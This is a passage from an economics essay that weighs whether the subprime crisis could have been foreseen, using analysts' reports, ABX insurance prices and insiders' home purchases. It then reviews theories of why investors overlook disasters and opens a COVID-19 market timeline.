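To test the first possibility, the economists estimated default models using only data from before 2005, then entered the house prices that followed. In one set of records, covering homes in Massachusetts, 9.2 per cent of the subprime borrowers who bought in 2004 had lost their homes to foreclosure by the end of 2007. A model fitted to data from 2000–04, when prices in the state only rose, accounted for almost 85 per cent of those foreclosures, and for 63 per cent of those among buyers in 2005. So an analyst who foresaw the fall in prices could have predicted many of the foreclosures, even from data that included no such fall.

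Oddly, a model that also used data from the Massachusetts slump of the early 1990s did worse, accounting for just over half of the foreclosures among 2004 buyers and a third of those among 2005 buyers. It gave less weight to whether the borrower had a subprime loan. The economist Nicholas Souleles, commenting on the paper, objected that when data from a period of rising prices are used to predict what happens when prices fall, the results depend on the form of the equation, and that nobody could have known beforehand which form would work. Gerardi and colleagues concede that an analyst who wanted a reassuring answer could have chosen a model that gave one.

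They also read what analysts at five banks (JPMorgan, Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, UBS and Lehman) wrote between 2004 and 2006. In June 2005 analysts at one of these banks declined to project losses for house-price falls steeper than 2.5 per cent a year, because their data contained no meaningful declines. By December they were estimating losses for a fall of 30 per cent on the coasts and 10 per cent inland. Tom Zimmerman of UBS subtitled a September 2005 presentation "Its (Almost) All About Home Prices". He later did better than the bank's statisticians by counting missed payments.

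JPMorgan's analysts had no national slump in house prices to study, so they compared cities. Among loans made in 2003, 20 per cent were behind on payments in Greeley, Colorado, where prices had since risen 6 per cent, compared with 2 per cent in Bakersfield, California, where prices had risen 88 per cent. Extending the bank's fitted curve to a 20 per cent fall in prices gives a delinquency rate of 35 per cent and losses of 4 per cent after two years. A comparable set of loans actually had a delinquency rate of 39 per cent and losses of 4.27 per cent.

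The rating agency Standard & Poor's was an exception. In September 2005 it tested a scenario in which house prices fell 30 per cent over two years for half the loans in a pool and 10 per cent for the other half. It predicted a total loss of 5.8 per cent and no defaults or downgrades among investment-grade tranches. Analysts at one bank replied that their loss estimate for the same scenario was more than twice as high. Gerardi and his co-authors infer that the agency underestimated the effect of house prices on foreclosures. Deborah Lucas, the paper's other discussant, thought it more likely that the agency understood this effect but misjudged the correlation between loans.

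Few analysts expected the fall. In December 2005 the same bank's analysts wrote that the risk of a national decline "appears remote", because house prices had not fallen in any year since at least 1972. A month earlier, another bank had pointed out that such claims hold only before adjusting for inflation. Jan Hatzius, an economist who took part in the discussion of the paper, recalled that most analysts he had spoken to refused to believe that prices could fall nationally in dollar terms, despite large regional falls in the United States and national ones abroad.

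Lucas accepted that investors understood the danger of falling house prices, but doubted that analysts reported how likely they really thought a fall was. Banks use research reports to sell securities, and a report that gave a housing crash a high probability would have discouraged clients from buying. After the crash, banks that had sold these securities also had a legal reason to say that nobody could have predicted it. Her objection is reasonable, so the stated probabilities need checking against market prices.

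### The price of insurance against subprime losses

The ABX index, which began trading in January 2006, measured the cost of insuring subprime mortgage-backed securities. Each version covered tranches with the same rating from 20 deals. The insurance was a credit default swap, a contract in which the buyer pays a yearly premium and the seller covers any losses on a debt. Each index started at about 100. If traders later expected larger losses, the index fell, and new buyers of insurance had to pay the difference from 100 upfront. With the index at 80, insuring $100 of securities cost $20 upfront plus the yearly premium.

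Insurance on the first index of BBB-rated tranches cost 1.54 per cent a year. Such a tranche had an expected life of about four years, so a seller would collect about $6 for each $100 insured. The seller would break even if the tranche had roughly a 6 per cent chance of losing everything, or a 12 per cent chance of losing half. People who sold this insurance with their own money must have thought the risk was no greater than that, and probably thought it was smaller, because sellers normally want a profit for bearing risk.

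This rough estimate is close to the 5 per cent that Lehman gave the meltdown scenario. Traders were dealing at prices that made sense only if a crash was unlikely, which suggests that Lehman's figure was more than sales talk. Unusual tolerance of risk, one of Lucas's explanations, cannot fully account for these prices, because even an investor indifferent to risk would not have accepted $6 to cover an expected loss of $25. The sellers either thought a crash unlikely or expected somebody else to bear the loss.

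In May 2006 the Chicago Mercantile Exchange opened a more direct market, in futures tied to the Case-Shiller house price indices. If an index stands at 100 and the future for next year trades at 95, traders expect a fall of about 5 per cent, apart from any risk premium. These futures could have been the clearest measure of expectations, but so few traded that a handful of orders could set the price. An investor who expected a crash could also make a better bet by buying insurance on a BBB tranche, which cost about 6 and could pay up to 100. Selling a future at 100 would gain about 14 in Lehman's meltdown scenario, in which house prices end up 14 per cent lower after three years.

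### The order in which prices moved

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| First half of 2006 | House prices still rising, at a single-digit annual rate; BBB index steady |
| Third quarter of 2006 | House prices start to fall; the figures appear near the end of the year |
| First quarter of 2007 | BBB index starts to fall |
| Summer of 2007 | Cost of insuring banks' debts jumps; AAA index shows first signs of trouble in August |
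| 9 October 2007 | S&P 500 reaches a record close of 1,565 |
| March 2008 | JPMorgan rescues Bear Stearns |
| September 2008 | Lehman Brothers files for bankruptcy |

According to Gerardi and colleagues, the cost of insuring the BBB tranches did not change during 2006. Martin Baily, another participant in the discussion, said ABX prices had dropped significantly between the first and second quarters of that year. The paper's chart of the BBB index shows no such drop, so he may have been comparing indices that covered different batches of loans.

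The BBB index turned within about three months of the first published fall in house prices. In February 2007 HSBC and New Century, two large subprime lenders, disclosed that their bad loans were worse than they had expected. This timing suggests that traders responded to the news fairly quickly but did not anticipate it. They were still quicker than some analysts. JPMorgan's monthly house price report was titled "Tentative stabilization in HPA" (home price appreciation) that February, "Continued stabilization in HPA" in March, and "Near the bottom on HPA" in September. The November report, on data for September, began with "UGLY!"

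In June 2007 two hedge funds run by Bear Stearns reported enormous losses on subprime investments. In July the rating agencies downgraded hundreds of subprime securities at once, and in August the French bank BNP Paribas stopped withdrawals from three funds because it could not value their holdings. The BBB index dropped sharply again, and the AAA index, which tracked safer securities, began to weaken about six months after the BBB index first had. The cost of insuring the debts of banks and other financial firms rose suddenly the same summer. *Ambiguity Shifts and the 2007-2008 Financial Crisis* (Boyarchenko, 2011) attributes part of that rise to investors' distrust of the information they had. Investors who suspect that their model of a firm is wrong give more weight to bad outcomes, which makes insurance on its debt more expensive and its shares cheaper.

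Bank shares fell more gradually, and most of the fall came later. Citigroup, which had lost more on mortgages than any other institution by June 2008, closed 2006 at about $56 a share. Its shares were at about $51 at the end of June 2007, $47 at the end of September and $29 at the end of the year. The company's shares were worth roughly $250 billion in the middle of 2007, and it reported losses of $42.9 billion over the following year. Investors who knew of those losses in June, and ignored taxes and any wider damage, should have marked the shares down by about 17 per cent. The shares had fallen 8 per cent since December, and some of that fall may have been unrelated to mortgages.

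Much of the lag probably came from uncertainty about who held the bad debt. Gorton (2008) argues in *The Subprime Panic* that trading in the ABX revealed information about the value of subprime securities, but that the chain of securities and off-balance-sheet companies had spread the risk in ways that were hard to trace. In the spring of 2007, an investor could see that somebody would lose money on BBB tranches but could not tell that Citigroup would. This uncertainty excuses shareholders more than bank managers, who could have found out what their banks owned.

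The wider stock market turned down later still, with the S&P 500 peaking about eight months after the BBB index began to fall. By June 2008 the 20 institutions with the largest mortgage-related losses had lost a total of $291 billion. This was about 2 per cent of the value of the companies in the S&P 500, and many of the institutions were European. Share prices in 2007 may therefore have reflected the direct losses fairly well, but not the panic and recession that followed, when the index lost more than half its value. Souleles thought these knock-on effects were much harder to forecast than the defaults.

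### Whether the ABX fell too far

By 2008 the ABX implied that pools of 2005 loans would lose about 18 per cent, close to Lehman's figure for a meltdown. But *The Bear's Lair* (Stanton and Wallace, 2011) found that prices for the AAA indices had fallen further than any reasonable assumption about defaults could explain, and that changes in those prices were only weakly related to how the underlying loans were performing.

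Collin-Dufresne (2009), in *Discussion of “The Bear’s lair”*, summarises a simple test from an early version of that paper. Even if more than half of borrowers defaulted and lenders recovered less than 10 per cent of each loan, the losses would not be consistent with the prices. For example, if half of the borrowers default and lenders recover 10 per cent of each loan, the pool loses 45 per cent. If lower-rated tranches absorb the first 20 per cent, the AAA tranches lose the other 25 out of their 80, or 31 per cent. Leaving aside interest and the risk premium, they should then be worth about 69 per cent of face value, and a lower price requires even worse assumptions.

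The small losses that AAA mortgage-backed securities eventually suffered don't prove that the price was too low, because the government intervened heavily and the outcome could have been worse. But Stanton and Wallace's test doesn't depend on the losses that actually occurred. They found that even disastrous losses could not explain the price.

A very high risk premium could account for some of the gap. Insurance on AAA securities paid out when banks were short of money, so they may have been willing to pay far more than the expected loss for it, and few firms had the spare capital to sell it. If so, the AAA index reflected the condition of banks more than that of mortgages, and the many institutions that used it to value their own holdings would have recorded larger losses than their loans were likely to suffer.

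### Mistaken beliefs or bad incentives

In the common account of the crisis, which Foote and his co-authors call the "inside job" story, people in the mortgage business knew the loans were bad and sold them to investors who did not. Lenders and banks earned fees when they made and packaged loans, and much of the risk was supposed to pass to someone else. This account fits the earlier finding by Rajan and colleagues that lenders who sold their loans stopped using information they didn't have to report. It also fits a US Senate subcommittee's report that Washington Mutual, a large lender, had selected loans for its securities because they were likely to default, and had not told the buyers.

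Incentives could also have encouraged banks to keep too much risk for themselves. Charles Schultze, commenting on the paper by Gerardi and his co-authors, observed that an employee who can expect bonuses for four or five good years, and will miss only one or two after a crash, has little reason to worry about the crash. Lucas, who favoured deliberate risk-taking as an explanation, noted that the extra interest on risky corporate debt had fallen by 2004 to less than half its historical average and stayed there until mid-2007, even as companies issued much more of this debt. She also thought investors should have taken the unprecedented rise in prices as a warning that they could fall just as sharply.

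Foote and colleagues argue instead that lenders, bankers and investors shared the same mistaken belief about house prices. Buyers of mortgage-backed securities had plenty of information. Sellers told them which loans lacked proof of income and published monthly payment records for every loan in a pool. Most of the supposedly new types of mortgage had existed for decades, and lenders had been selling their loans since the 1950s. Above all, the people closest to the business lost the most. Six of the ten institutions with the largest losses owned companies that made subprime loans, and Bear Stearns executives were major investors in the two hedge funds that failed in 2007.

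The argument from losses is weaker than it looks for the institutions, because a bank can lose money without its employees losing theirs. A trader could have collected bonuses from 2003 to 2006 and kept most of them while shareholders paid for the crash. The Bear Stearns executives are better evidence because they had invested their own money, but there were only a few of them.

Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014), in *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, looked at how a larger group of insiders had managed their own money. They searched property records for homes bought and sold by mid-level managers who attended an industry conference, the 2006 American Securitization Forum. They compared these managers with stock analysts and lawyers, who had no special knowledge of mortgages. A manager's job and bonus already depended on housing, so one who expected a crash had good reason to sell a home while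 prices were high, or at least not to buy a second or bigger one.

On average, the managers who packaged mortgages failed to time the market and showed no special caution between 2004 and 2006, and some groups of them added to their housing exposure particularly aggressively. In a preliminary version of their paper, Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2012) also found that real estate lawyers had done better than the managers in their own transactions. Some people who worked with property may therefore have sensed a danger that the managers apparently missed.

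From 2000 to 2010, the managers paid an average of $760,000 for a home, the analysts $1.03 million and the lawyers $485,000, so differences in income or city may have affected when they bought. Moving house is also expensive and disruptive, so a family might stay put even if it expected prices to fall by 10 per cent. That could explain why managers did not sell, but not why some bought more. The study provides little evidence about senior executives, or about people who knew that particular loans were fraudulent and thought that rising prices would cover the losses.

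This last possibility shows how both explanations can be partly right. If house prices rise, a lender can recover its money even from a borrower who lied about his income, so careless or dishonest lending does little visible harm. Bad incentives help explain why lenders made such poor loans, but the belief that house prices would not fall better explains why banks kept so many of the resulting securities and why their managers bought houses.

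### The investors who bet on a fall

A minority did expect a fall. Economists disagreed in 2005 over whether house prices were too high, and the pessimists included Andreas Lehnert, who later co-wrote the paper on analysts' forecasts. Among investors, the biggest winner was John Paulson, a hedge fund manager who had specialised in mergers and never traded mortgages. He bought insurance on billions of dollars of subprime securities in 2006 and 2007 and made $15 billion. Michael Burry, a doctor turned fund manager, read the prospectuses of dozens of mortgage deals and made almost $1 billion for his fund with a similar bet. *Not Quite Out of the Woods* (Rose-Smith, 2008) reports that by June 2008 hedge fund managers could look back on betting against the ABX as a contender for the best trade of 2007.

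Paulson relied on public data and simple arithmetic. His colleague Paolo Pellegrini found that house prices had risen 1.4 per cent a year after inflation between 1975 and 2000, and more than 7 per cent a year over the next five years. Pellegrini concluded that they would have to fall by almost 40 per cent to return to trend. Those two growth rates alone imply a fall of only about a quarter, so he must have drawn the trend line differently. Even that fall would have been worse than Lehman's meltdown scenario.

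The hindsight problem applies to Paulson and Burry too, so their success does not prove that the crash was highly probable. At premiums like those on the first BBB index, the bet was worth making even if the chance of a crash was only 15 or 20 per cent. Paulson struggled to raise money for it. One potential investor pointed out that leading mortgage specialists were far more optimistic than Paulson, who came from the merger business and was new to mortgages.

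Before the ABX launched in January 2006, pessimists had no cheap, standard way to bet against subprime securities, so prices mostly reflected the views of people willing to buy them. If many well-funded investors had already thought a crash was likely, their demand for insurance should have pushed the BBB index down within weeks, but the index stayed where it was for a year.

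## Theories of why investors overlook disasters, 1984 to 2019

In 2005 Lehman's analysts gave a national housing meltdown a 5 per cent chance, and the first price of insurance on BBB subprime tranches implied a similar figure. A careful investor with only a short, calm record to go on might have picked much the same number, even though both estimates look like neglect in hindsight. Theories of why investors overlook disasters therefore need a benchmark for what a sensible investor would have believed.

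### What a rational investor can learn from a short record

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out in the eighteenth century how to estimate the chance of an event by counting past cases. If the event has happened in k of the last n years, his rule of succession puts its chance of happening next year at

(k + 1)/(n + 2)

The rule assumes that the years are independent, that the true chance never changes, and that the investor first considered every chance between 0 and 100 per cent equally plausible. The estimated annual chance falls with each year that passes without the event, but never reaches zero. It is 8.3 per cent after ten years, 1/62 (about 1.6 per cent) after 60, and 1.0 per cent after 100.

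By 2005 the United States had gone about 60 years without a large national fall in house prices. From that record, Laplace's rule gives a 4.7 per cent chance of such a fall within three years, almost exactly Lehman's figure. Over four years it gives 6.2 per cent, close to the chance of a total loss at which sellers of BBB insurance would have broken even. The match is partly luck, because the rule's starting assumption is arbitrary. Still, low odds on a disaster do not alone show that investors made a psychological mistake.

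This defence has two limits. An investor with 80 years of data, including the housing slump of the early 1930s, would have put the chance over three years at 7.1 per cent. The rule also uses only the count of years, whereas a rational investor in 2005 would have noticed that house prices had been rising by 7 per cent a year after inflation. Investors were neglecting the risk, rather than learning sensibly, if they ignored evidence that they could easily have used.

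### Disaster myopia

The theory of disaster myopia came out of the debt crisis that began in August 1982, when Mexico and then other developing countries had trouble repaying foreign banks. Guttentag and Herring first published their framework in 1984 and applied it to this lending in *Disaster Myopia in International Banking* (1986). Eight of the ten largest American banks had lent more than their equity to five troubled countries (Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Mexico and Yugoslavia), and three had lent more than twice their equity.

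Guttentag and Herring trace the banks' behaviour to two mental shortcuts. People judge how likely an event is partly by how easily they can recall an example, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. As years pass without a disaster, examples become harder to recall and another disaster seems less likely. Managers also have limited attention, so once a probability drops below some threshold, they treat it as zero. Surveys of 3,000 American homeowners in areas prone to floods and earthquakes had found both shortcuts in decisions about insurance.

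A rational learner also lowers their estimate of the probability of disaster as calm years pass. Guttentag and Herring acknowledge this, and say that the estimate eventually reaches zero too when disasters are very far apart. Under Laplace's rule the estimate never reaches zero, so the threshold is important. A lender who followed the rule but treated any chance below 2 per cent as zero would stop charging for the risk after 49 years of calm.

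Competition can then spread the mistake. Suppose a country has a 2 per cent chance of defaulting each year, and a default costs the bank half of what it lent. A prudent bank needs to charge an extra 1 per cent a year to cover this. A rival that ignores the risk can charge less and take the business, and has a two in three chance of going twenty years without a default. By then the prudent bank may have given up this kind of lending. Guttentag and Herring therefore doubt that market discipline corrects beliefs about very rare events.

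The history of foreign lending fits this account fairly well. American investors bought some 800 issues of foreign bonds in the 1920s and saw no major default that decade, but by 1937 borrowers were at least partly in default on 84 per cent of them. Forty years later, few bankers remembered that episode. In the 1970s Citibank lost an average of 0.29 per cent a year on foreign loans and 0.70 per cent on domestic ones, so recent experience made foreign lending look safer. Guttentag and Herring also cite estimates by the economist Sebastian Edwards, who inferred the perceived chance of default from interest rates on loans to five Latin American countries. Between 1976 and 1980 the perceived chance rose significantly only for Venezuela and fell for Argentina, Mexico and Uruguay, although their debts were growing.

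Another reason bankers didn't study the risk was that they believed they could withdraw their money in time. They made short-term loans so that they could decline to renew them at the first sign of trouble. One bank can do this, but a country can't repay all its banks at once, and if well-informed banks try to withdraw, they are likely to set off the crisis.

Guttentag and Herring concede that nobody can prove disaster myopia, even after a disaster, because nobody knows what the true probability was. Other explanations fit the same facts. Bankers who saw the danger might have lent just as much, because loan officers earned bonuses on new loans and had often changed jobs before the loans went bad, and because banks expected governments to rescue them if they all got into trouble together.

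The two economists are harder than most to accuse of hindsight, because they had warned of rising risk in this market in May 1980, more than two years before the crisis. In 1986 they also warned that banks had come to depend on short-term borrowing from one another and could lose it suddenly, a danger that had not yet produced an international crisis. Banks did become afraid to lend to one another in August 2007, but the 21-year gap shows that the theory is little help in predicting when a disaster will happen. According to Knowledge at Wharton, Herring and Susan Wachter later found evidence of disaster myopia in banks' property lending as well. Herring thinks commercial property is especially prone to excessive optimism because pessimists have no organised market in which to bet against it and new buildings take two to eight years to appear.

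### Rare-disaster models

Another group of economists assumes the opposite, that investors always have disasters in mind and demand higher returns because of them. These economists were trying to solve the equity premium puzzle, which Rajnish Mehra and Edward Prescott described in 1985. In the big industrial economies, shares have returned about 7 percentage points a year more than short-term government bills, far more than standard theory can justify by the ordinary ups and downs of the economy. Thomas Rietz proposed in 1988 that investors were demanding compensation for the small chance of something like the Great Depression. Most economists thought his disasters were too large and too frequent to be realistic.

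Barro (2006), in *Rare Disasters and Asset Markets in the Twentieth Century*, answered this objection by counting disasters. In 35 countries over 100 years, he found 60 falls in output per person of 15 per cent or more, excluding the demobilisations after the world wars, which is a frequency of 1.7 per cent a year. The average fall was 29 per cent and the largest was 64 per cent, in Germany and Greece around the Second World War. An investor who knew no foreign history but had lived through 60 calm years would have estimated almost the same risk using Laplace's rule.

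Slightly rearranged, Barro's formula for the premium on shares over government bills is

premium = aσ² + p(1 − q) × average of { b × [1/(1 − b)ᵃ − 1] }

Here a measures how strongly people dislike risk, and σ is the normal year-to-year variation in economic growth. The yearly chance of a disaster is p, the share of output it destroys is b, and the chance that bills also lose value in the disaster, usually through inflation, is q. The fraction 1/(1 − b)ᵃ shows how much more an extra dollar is worth to people after losing part of their income.

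Barro uses 4 for a, 2 per cent for σ, 1.7 per cent for p and 0.4 for q. Suppose every disaster destroyed 40 per cent of output. An extra dollar during a disaster would then be worth 1/0.6⁴ = 7.7 times as much as in normal times, and the disaster part of the premium would be 0.017 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 6.7 = 2.7 per cent. Ordinary variation adds 4 × 0.02² = 0.16 per cent, for a total of 2.9 per cent a year. With the actual mixture of disaster sizes, Barro gets 3.6 per cent. Companies also borrow, which makes their shares riskier. Allowing for a typical amount of debt raises the premium to 5.4 per cent, not far from the 7 per cent that shares have earned.

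On this view, high returns in calm times are mostly payment for bearing a risk. Luck plays a small part, since looking only at periods without a disaster raises the premium in Barro's model by about 0.4 percentage points.

The result depends heavily on the worst cases. If all disasters were of the average size, 29 per cent, the premium before allowing for company debt would be 1.0 per cent, and if they all destroyed half of output it would be 7.8 per cent. When Barro's 60 disasters are put through the formula one at a time, about two thirds of the disaster part of the premium comes from the wartime collapses of Germany, Greece, Austria, the Philippines and South Korea. The explanation therefore requires American shareholders to believe that the United States could suffer similar losses. Assuming slightly less dislike of risk, by setting a at 3, also cuts the premium after allowing for company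 debt from 5.4 to 2.4 per cent. Barro and Ursua (2011), in *Rare Macroeconomic Disasters*, used longer records, covering output in 40 countries and consumption in 28. These records improve the estimate of how often disasters happen, but they can't show that investors had such disasters in mind.

In the model, a greater risk of disaster raises share prices, which makes it hard to read fear in them. If the chance of a worldwide disaster rises from 1.7 to 2.5 per cent a year, share prices rise from about 20 times earnings to 37 times. People want to save more when the future looks dangerous, and this lowers interest rates so much that even shares become more expensive. The expected return on government bills drops from 3.5 per cent to −0.7 per cent, so alarm would show up mainly in low interest rates. But share prices fell when war threatened in 1914, 1950 and 1962.

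Xavier Gabaix's *Variable Rare Disasters* (2012) lets the expected severity of disasters change over time and differ between assets. If investors come to think that shares would lose more in a disaster, share prices fall at once, even if a disaster is no more likely. This makes the theory more realistic but harder to test, because Fama's joint-hypothesis problem fully applies. Nobody observes how severe investors expect the next disaster to be, so a defender of the theory can explain almost any movement in prices by saying that this expectation changed.

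### Neglected risks

After the subprime crisis, Gennaioli, Shleifer and Vishny's *Neglected Risks, Financial Innovation, and Financial Fragility* (2012) returned to the idea that investors overlook disasters, and explained why so much money is at stake when they finally notice the risk. In the paper's model, investors badly want safe assets but government bonds are scarce, so banks make substitutes out of risky loans. Investors and banks both consider only the two most likely of three possible outcomes.

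For example, suppose a bank owns loans that repay $120 if the economy grows, $80 in a mild downturn and $40 in a recession. It sells claims that promise $1 each.

| | Growth | Downturn | Recession |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repayment on the bank's loans | $120 | $80 | $40 |
| True probability at the start | 90% | 5.5% | 4.5% |
| True probability after bad news | 88.5% | 5.6% | 5.8% |
| Payment per claim if the bank has sold 40 | $1 | $1 | $1 |
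| Payment per claim if the bank has sold 80 | $1 | $1 | $0.50 |

A recession is the least likely of the three outcomes, so nobody thinks of it. People assume the worst that can happen is the downturn, so the bank sells 80 claims that look as safe as government bonds. If everyone considered all three outcomes, the bank could sell only 40 safe claims, because a recession would leave it with $40.

Then mildly bad news arrives, which in this example has a 50 per cent chance of appearing before growth, 52 per cent before a downturn and 66 per cent before a recession. It raises the true probability of a recession only from 4.5 to 5.8 per cent, but that is enough to make a recession the second most likely outcome, ahead of a downturn. Investors now think of a recession for the first time and see that their claims might pay 50 cents.

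A patient buyer would still pay about 97 cents for each claim, because the claim will probably pay in full. But investors bought the claims because they wanted no risk, so they try to sell them and buy government bonds. If the bank has enough cash to buy the claims back, the price stays near 97 cents. If the bank has already spent the money, the price drops towards 50 cents and government bonds become more expensive. The news was minor, but the damage is large because the bank sold twice as many claims as it could safely honour. In the model, prices can crash even if nobody has borrowed.

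Gennaioli and colleagues give two cases besides subprime. In the 1980s investment banks sold collateralized mortgage obligations, bonds designed to pay steadily even when homeowners repaid their mortgages early. The design worked as long as early repayments followed past patterns. In the early 1990s the Federal Reserve cut interest rates sharply, homeowners refinanced in unprecedented numbers, and even the best-protected of these bonds lost much of their value. Money market funds, which invest in short-term debt, aimed never to let a share fall below $1. In September 2008 the Reserve Fund lost money on Lehman's debt and its shares fell below $1, and investors pulled hundreds of billions of dollars out of similar funds.

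The model makes the extreme assumption that investors care only about the worst outcome they can think of, though Gennaioli and his co-authors report similar results with more ordinary preferences. A bigger problem is that Lehman's analysts had described the housing meltdown in writing and given it a probability. Gennaioli and his co-authors accept that investors knew house prices could fall, but think investors were surprised by how fast prices fell and how sharply AAA-rated CDOs responded. This is plausible for CDOs, where small errors in the assumptions led to enormous losses, but it weakens the theory as an account of ordinary subprime bonds. The neglected risk is also easier to identify after the crash than before it.

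### Bank shares after credit booms

Rare-disaster models and theories of neglect make opposite predictions about returns when danger is rising. If investors see the danger, they should pay less for shares and earn more on average as a reward for the risk. If they overlook it, they pay too much and later earn less. Baron and Xiong (2017) tested this in *Credit Expansion and Neglected Crash Risk*, using bank shares in 20 developed economies from 1920 to 2012. Bank shareholders are a good group to study because they lose heavily in a financial crisis, while governments often protect depositors.

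Baron and Xiong measured credit booms by how much bank lending had grown relative to GDP over the previous three years. They compared each country only with its own past, using figures investors could have known at the time. They defined a crash as a quarter in which bank shares returned at least 30 percentage points less than short-term interest. The chance of a crash within three years was normally 19.3 per cent, and it rose by 5.4 percentage points when credit growth was one standard deviation above normal.

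Shareholders did not get paid for this extra risk. The same increase in lending lowered the average return on bank shares over the next three years by 11.4 percentage points. After lending booms that exceeded 95 per cent of a country's earlier readings, the average three-year return was −37.3 per cent relative to short-term interest. Baron and Xiong use logarithmic returns, so this corresponds to a loss of about 31 per cent.

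The negative sign matters because investors who understood the risk would not normally hold bank shares that they expected to do worse than a safe deposit. Investors who feel bold in a boom may accept a very small reward for risk, but that would only bring the expected return down towards the interest rate. Baron and Xiong conclude that shareholders were too optimistic or overlooked the chance of a crash. This bears on the argument over bad incentives, because it suggests that bankers who took big risks were often doing what their shareholders wanted.

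Other markets show a similar pattern. *Is Risk Mispriced* (2023) reports that when credit growth rises by one standard deviation, expected excess returns are about 2 per cent lower on shares and 1 to 1.5 per cent lower on housing. It also cites Arvind Krishnamurthy and Tyler Muir, who found that in the years before financial crises, the extra interest lenders charged on risky debt was about 25 per cent below its average, even though risk was unusually high.

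This is the strongest statistical evidence that investors neglect disasters, but Baron and Xiong's large booms amount to only 19 separate historical episodes. The losses remain significant when each episode counts only once, and the main results hold for 1950 to 2003, a period that excludes the Great Depression and the crisis of 2008. Credit growth alone explains only about 13 per cent of the variation in three-year returns, so it would have predicted the outcome of any single boom poorly.

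Investors who learn rationally from evidence also have a partial excuse for overlooking the risk. Bank lending figures were public throughout the period, but the knowledge that fast lending growth leads to losses came from comparing almost a century of data across 20 countries. An investor in the 1920s could see the boom in banks' annual reports but had no such comparison to consult. Lack of evidence was a much weaker excuse by 2006. Baron and Xiong conclude that market prices give poor warning of financial crises and that lending growth is a more promising signal.

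### Narrative economics

Robert Shiller argued that stories about the economy spread from person to person like a disease and change how people spend and invest. He made this argument in a 2017 address to the American Economic Association and a 2019 book, both called *Narrative Economics*. If he is right, a danger can be public knowledge and still have little effect on prices because nobody is telling a memorable story about it.

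Shiller applied a standard model of epidemics to stories. People who have not heard a story can catch it from those telling it, and the tellers gradually lose interest. Suppose each teller would pass the story to 0.3 people a week if nobody had heard it yet, and 20 per cent of tellers lose interest each week. At first, each teller passes it to 0.3/0.2 = 1.5 people on average, and the number of tellers grows until about a third of the population has heard the story, then falls. If 35 per cent lose interest each week instead, each teller passes it to fewer than one person on average and the story dies out. A small difference in how memorable a story is can therefore determine whether millions of people hear it.

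The EntreMed episode fits this theory well, because a vivid Sunday article moved the company's shares far more than earlier reports of the same science had. The 1918 influenza partly fits too, because the war may have drawn attention away from other news. But the pandemic's small effect on prices may also have been correct.

The theory has more trouble explaining July 1914, because popular novels and Angell's best-seller had given investors plenty of stories about a great war, yet they stayed calm. Shiller could reply that a story affects prices only while it is spreading, and that in early July people in the City were talking about Ulster. That may be true, but such a reply shows how easily the theory can explain an outcome that is already known. Researchers can count how often a phrase appears in old newspapers, but they cannot tell from the count whether the story moved prices or journalists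 told it because prices had moved. No one can yet measure beforehand how contagious a new story will be.

### Belief scarring

*The Tail That Wags the Economy*, which Julian Kozlowski, Laura Veldkamp and Venky Venkateswaran circulated in 2015, models how beliefs change after a disaster. People in the model do not know how likely extreme events are, so they estimate the odds from all the data they have. An extreme year changes their estimate a great deal, while an ordinary year hardly changes it because they have seen many like it. The extreme observation stays in the data, so much of the fear persists, an effect economists call belief scarring.

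Laplace's rule gives a simple version. After 60 calm years, the estimated chance of disaster is 1.6 per cent. If disaster strikes in the 61st year, the estimate nearly doubles to 2/63, or 3.2 per cent. It then takes another 61 calm years to return to 1.6 per cent. People who revise their estimates this way are being rational rather than emotional, because they had very little information about disasters and one new case added a lot to it.

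The three economists used the theory to explain why the American economy did not return to its earlier path after 2008. In a 2019 companion paper, they applied it to interest rates, which stayed low for years after the crisis. People who had seen that a financial collapse was possible wanted to hold more safe assets, which kept the return on those assets low. Option prices support this, because insurance against very large falls in share prices remained expensive long after the market had recovered.

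Low interest rates have many other possible causes, including central bank policy and ageing populations. The theory also depends on Kozlowski and his co-authors starting their American data in 1950, which makes the crash of 2008 look almost unprecedented. Someone who included the 1930s would have been less surprised and changed their beliefs less. Starting in 1950 may describe investors accurately, because few of those trading in 2008 remembered the Depression. But if so, they were ignoring old evidence, which is close to what Guttentag and Herring mean by myopia.

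### When each theory expects prices to change

All these theories allow for a sudden fall in prices, so a crash alone does not show which is right. They differ more in what they predict for the calm before a crash and the years after it.

| Theory | Before the threat is obvious | When prices change | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational learning from few data | Prices include a small chance of disaster | With each piece of relevant evidence | Investors ignore useful public evidence, such as other countries' records |
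| Disaster myopia | After a long calm, investors charge nothing for the risk | When the disaster happens, despite earlier warnings | The charge for risk stays high through decades of calm |
| Rare-disaster models | Investors always charge for the risk | At once, whenever its chance or severity changes | Average returns are low or negative after public signs of danger |
| Neglected risks | Banks sell large amounts of seemingly safe securities | Abruptly, on modest news that brings the risk to mind | Investors had already considered the risk and charged for it |
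| Narrative economics | Prices ignore dangers that nobody talks about | When a story spreads, even if its facts are old | Prices move before the story spreads, or a spreading story leaves them unchanged |
| Belief scarring | Prices include too little risk until a disaster enters the data | At the disaster, with fear lasting for decades | The price of insurance against extreme losses soon returns to its old level |

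The subprime episode gives some support to the theory of neglected risks. Rational learning can explain why the price of insurance on BBB tranches moved only after house prices had begun to fall, but not why the AAA indices later dropped further than any plausible defaults could justify. A rush out of securities that had seemed perfectly safe can explain that drop, especially when banks were too short of cash to buy them.

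Disaster myopia and a low but positive estimate of the risk explain the calm in July 1914 about equally well. Europe had gone 99 years without a general war, which fits disaster myopia. But shareholders in Brussels had marked prices down for wars that never came, so they, at least, had not set the chance of war to zero.

Belief scarring and disaster myopia both imply that people who have recently been through a disaster will react faster to the next one of its kind. The 1930s are a poor test because investors also had years of public warning. A better test compares places with different histories that face the same threat at the same time, as when COVID-19 reached countries that had suffered from SARS in 2003 and countries that had not.

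## January and February 2020, when share prices barely reacted to the virus

Investors had more public warning of COVID-19, much of it in official announcements, than they had of war in July 1914. The World Health Organization (WHO) learned of the first cases on 31 December 2019. Seven weeks later, on 19 February 2020, the S&P 500 closed at a record high, and the crash began on 24 February.

### Seven weeks of news and prices

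Most of the dates below come from timelines in *Feverish Stock Price Reactions to COVID-19* (Ramelli and Wagner, 2020) and *Combating the COVID-19 pandemic* (Ru, Yang and Zou, 2020).

| Date | Public information | S&P 500 close |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December | WHO learns of pneumonia cases in Wuhan | 3,231 |
| 13 January | Thailand reports the first case outside China | 3,288 |
| 20–21 January | China confirms that the virus passes between people; first American case | 3,321 |
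| 23 January | China locks down Wuhan and nearby cities | 3,326 |
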